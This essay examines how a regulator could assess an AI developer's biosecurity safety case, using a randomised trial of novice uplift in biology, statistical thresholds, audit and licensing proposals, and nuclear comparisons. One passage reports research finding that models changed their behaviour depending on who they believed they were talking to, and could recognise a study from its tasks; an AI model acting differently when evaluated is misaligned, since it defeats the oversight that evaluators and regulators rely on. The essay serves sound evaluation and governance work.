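In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks they attempted used low-risk materials and were proxies for skills that someone could misuse.

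The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance could easily explain. Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

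People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the agency can accept

The agency has good reason to rely on how the researchers ran the trial, because randomised trials have recognised rules. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before participants started and their analysis plan before learning who was in which group. An outside ethics board approved the protocol, and an independent statistician assigned participants to groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

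The agency should still check some of the records, as a peer reviewer would for a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial ended, because participants had received only small amounts of material. They also changed the statistical test when few participants finished. Both changes seem reasonable, and the researchers say they made them before knowing who was in which group.

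The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Employees of several AI companies helped design and run the trial. According to Hong and colleagues, funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. If the records support this account, the agency can accept the trial's figures without repeating the work.

### Two rules for "no substantial help"

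Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. Cedar therefore proposes its own rule, under which a model passes if a trial finds no statistically significant difference. The trial's result easily meets this rule.

A model can also pass Cedar's rule because the trial was too weak to detect its effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, the researchers later calculated. A model that doubled the odds would therefore pass Cedar's rule about 64% of the time. With only ten people in each group, a model that doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13% would pass about 98% of the time.

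The agency instead wants evidence that rules out a large effect. It divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it, and requires the upper end of the 95% interval for this ratio to be below 2. On the main measure, the ratio is 0.79, but its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end is also 2.62 for the pooled estimate for a typical task, and 2.35 for the pooled estimate for the core sequence. Cedar's evidence fails on all three because the trial was too small to rule out that the models helped substantially, but this does not show that they did.

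The developer would need a much larger trial to pass the agency's rule. If a model gives no help, so that 6.6% of people succeed with or without it, the developer would need about 900 participants, by a rough calculation, to have an 80% chance of passing.

A developer could test fewer people by choosing easier tasks, but easier tasks can hide a large effect. In the easiest core task, 55.3% of people without AI succeeded. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. The agency therefore has to specify the tasks as well as the limit.

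It also has to justify the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that regulators start with an acceptable level of risk, model how a system could cause harm, and use this to help set capability limits. The paper recommends that companies base decisions mainly on the capability limits, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

If Cedar's model doubled novices' success rate, the number of added successes would depend on how often novices succeed without AI. Doubling a rate of 1 in 1,000 adds one success per 1,000 attempts, while doubling the trial's rate of 6.6% adds 66. The trial cannot show how often novices would succeed at the real activity, partly because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The limit of 2 is therefore a judgement about acceptable risk, which Koessler and colleagues think regulators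 have the most legitimacy to make.

### The parts with no recognised method

Even a larger trial of the same models would provide little evidence about Cedar's new model. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about six weeks into the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill at using them keep improving.

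There is no accepted method for applying one model's results to the next. Written tests are a poor substitute for a new trial, because models had already outscored experts on some biology tests when they gave these novices only modest help.

The agency can make a pessimistic assumption instead. Before the results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio was too high for the 2025 models, but the agency could assume that it holds for Cedar's model until Cedar shows otherwise. Cedar would then have to run a new trial, base its argument on its safeguards instead, or accept a narrower release.

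The agency needs direct expert review to judge whether the trial represents the real danger. Its specialists might worry more about people with some training than about complete novices. They might also expect determined users to get more out of the models than the participants did, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis. In Cedar's favour, the trial's models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. If Cedar's public version has effective classifiers, users should get less help from it than from the unprotected model.

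| Part of Cedar's case | Recognised method? | Who checked its use | Agency's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers ran the trial properly | Yes | Ethics board; agency, from a sample of records | Accept |
| The help is not "substantial" | No agreed limit | Nobody | Set an interim criterion |
| The results apply to the new model | No | Nobody | Make a pessimistic assumption or require a new trial |
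| The trial represents the real danger | No | Advisory board, for the trial's design | Use direct expert review |
| The claim stays true after release | No agreed trigger for a new review | Nobody | Limit the release and set an expiry date |

The agency refuses the public release but will let Cedar offer the model to research institutions that vet their users, only if Cedar shows that the vetting works and that outsiders cannot easily get access. Limiting the release this way excludes most of the people Cedar's claim is about. The agency has the most leverage while Cedar still needs its permission. McGaffigan made a similar argument about the NRC and its voluntary rules.

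### Expiry and replacement

The agency publishes the limit of 2 as an interim criterion that lasts for 12 months. If a standards body publishes a method for measuring how much a model helps novices, the agency has 90 days to endorse it, endorse it with exceptions or explain why it will not. If no standard appears, the agency can renew the criterion once, after reviewing new evidence and taking public comments.

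If the agency does neither, the criterion lapses, and developers can release new models only to vetted users. This strict default gives developers a reason to help finish the standard instead of delaying it.

Each approval also needs an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new review.

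The agency could use simple triggers for review in the meantime. Cedar's approval might end after six months, or earlier if Cedar changes the model or if the model's score on a fixed set of biology tests rises by more than 10%. Some reviews will prove unnecessary, but Cedar and the agency will both know when one is due.

### Proposals for audits and licences

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and checking whether practice matches policy. The two highest levels, neither of which is feasible yet, involve continuous monitoring, and the highest is meant to detect deliberate deception even by a company with great resources.

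They recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that advocates independent audits. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

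The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a finding. They do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Even if an audit at the highest level established almost beyond doubt that Cedar's model doubles novices' success rate, someone would still have to decide whether to allow that increase. Brundage and colleagues also do not settle which companies would need the two highest levels.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside audits and for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). He based his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator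 in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that the thresholds and assessor organisations the plan depends on do not exist yet.

In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Passing the review could later become compulsory for the US market. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about SAFA, their planned standards body.

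Hassabis did not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The timing could also be a problem for a case like Cedar's. The novice trial took eight weeks, not counting the analysis, so reviewers with 30 days could check such a trial but would not have time to run their own.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier. The bill was pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says the verifier would assess whether a developer's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". By contrast, the audits Illinois will require from 2028 mainly test whether a developer complies with the law and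 its own framework.

The bill defines "acceptable levels", but someone would probably still have to turn the definition into a limit for each kind of harm, such as the ratio for Cedar's model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would take precedence over new state audit laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

US officials have already controlled model releases without a published criterion. In *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member describes how the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to be limited to a small group of US companies at the government's request. He argued that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had in practice become a licensing system, but that nobody, including the administration, knew what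 a developer had to show. He expected officials to keep refusing public releases until they had a standard. With an interim criterion like the agency's limit of 2, a developer would at least know what evidence to collect.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because an accident in either could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. The paper compares AI with civilian power plants, which is its answer to critics of nuclear analogies who say AI lacks the centralised control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons.

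Their reply doesn't solve the measurement problem. Reactor operators and regulators share a measure of risk, core damage frequency, which they can compare with published limits. The ratio for Cedar's model depends heavily on which tasks the agency chooses, and it doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe.

Nuclear analysts also know a lot about how failures combine. They can explain why two valves of the same type may fail together, and correct their calculations for it. In the novice trial, multiplying the estimated ratio of 1.42 across the three core tasks would give almost 2.9, but the researchers' model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the whole sequence. One likely reason is that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Researchers can model this tendency after a trial, but nobody has a theory that predicts the ratio for a new AI model.

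An AI model, unlike a pump, may also respond differently to different testers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research lab Transluce found in August 2026 that models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Trials with real novices may reduce this problem, though a model could still recognise the study from the tasks.

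The NRC can keep using a standard from 2009 because reactors change slowly. AI models change faster, and those in the novice trial had successors before Hong and colleagues published their results. An AI standard that took as long to finish as the reactor shutdown standard would probably describe tests for models that nobody used any more.

The contrast isn't absolute, because nuclear analysts still disagree about how to model human error, and the US shutdown standard is unfinished partly for lack of data. Some lessons from the nuclear industry also don't depend on physics. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while formal procedures appeared to be in order. An AI developer could do the same, so the agency has reason to ask what Cedar chose not to test.

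### Capture, false assurance, delay and scarce expertise

AI companies could influence the people who check them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that such evaluators would befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them.

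Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait before moving to or from an AI company, and to disclose their financial ties. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. In a trial, registration and blinding make it harder for a funder to influence the result, but the funder can still influence the question. A company that expects its model to help trained biologists more than novices might prefer to pay for a trial of novices. The agency should therefore choose the question, even if the industry pays for the trial.

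A review could also give people false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that building tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very hard.

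The agency can reduce this danger by publishing its reasons for each part of the decision, including the parts it accepted based on an assumption. Few customers will read them, but journalists and rival developers might. Without a review, Cedar could still advertise that a trial had found no significant difference, without mentioning that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds.

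Delay is harder to avoid. A trial with 900 participants might take so long to organise that Cedar would have replaced the model before the results came out. Researchers with legitimate uses would also have to wait, though the narrower release would help many of them. Several developers could share one control group without AI, which would make each trial cheaper, and they could start the trials before their models were finished. If a finished model then differed much from the tested version, the agency would again need a pessimistic assumption.

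The shortage of experts affects both the agency and the auditors. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations should work together, and that people who recently left an AI company should do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor.

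Dividing the safety case into parts also reduces the number of frontier AI specialists the agency needs. Statisticians can judge the trial, and biosecurity specialists can judge whether its tasks resemble the real danger. Many people in both fields work outside AI companies. The agency needs frontier AI specialists mainly to assess how much Cedar's new model differs from the ones in the trial.
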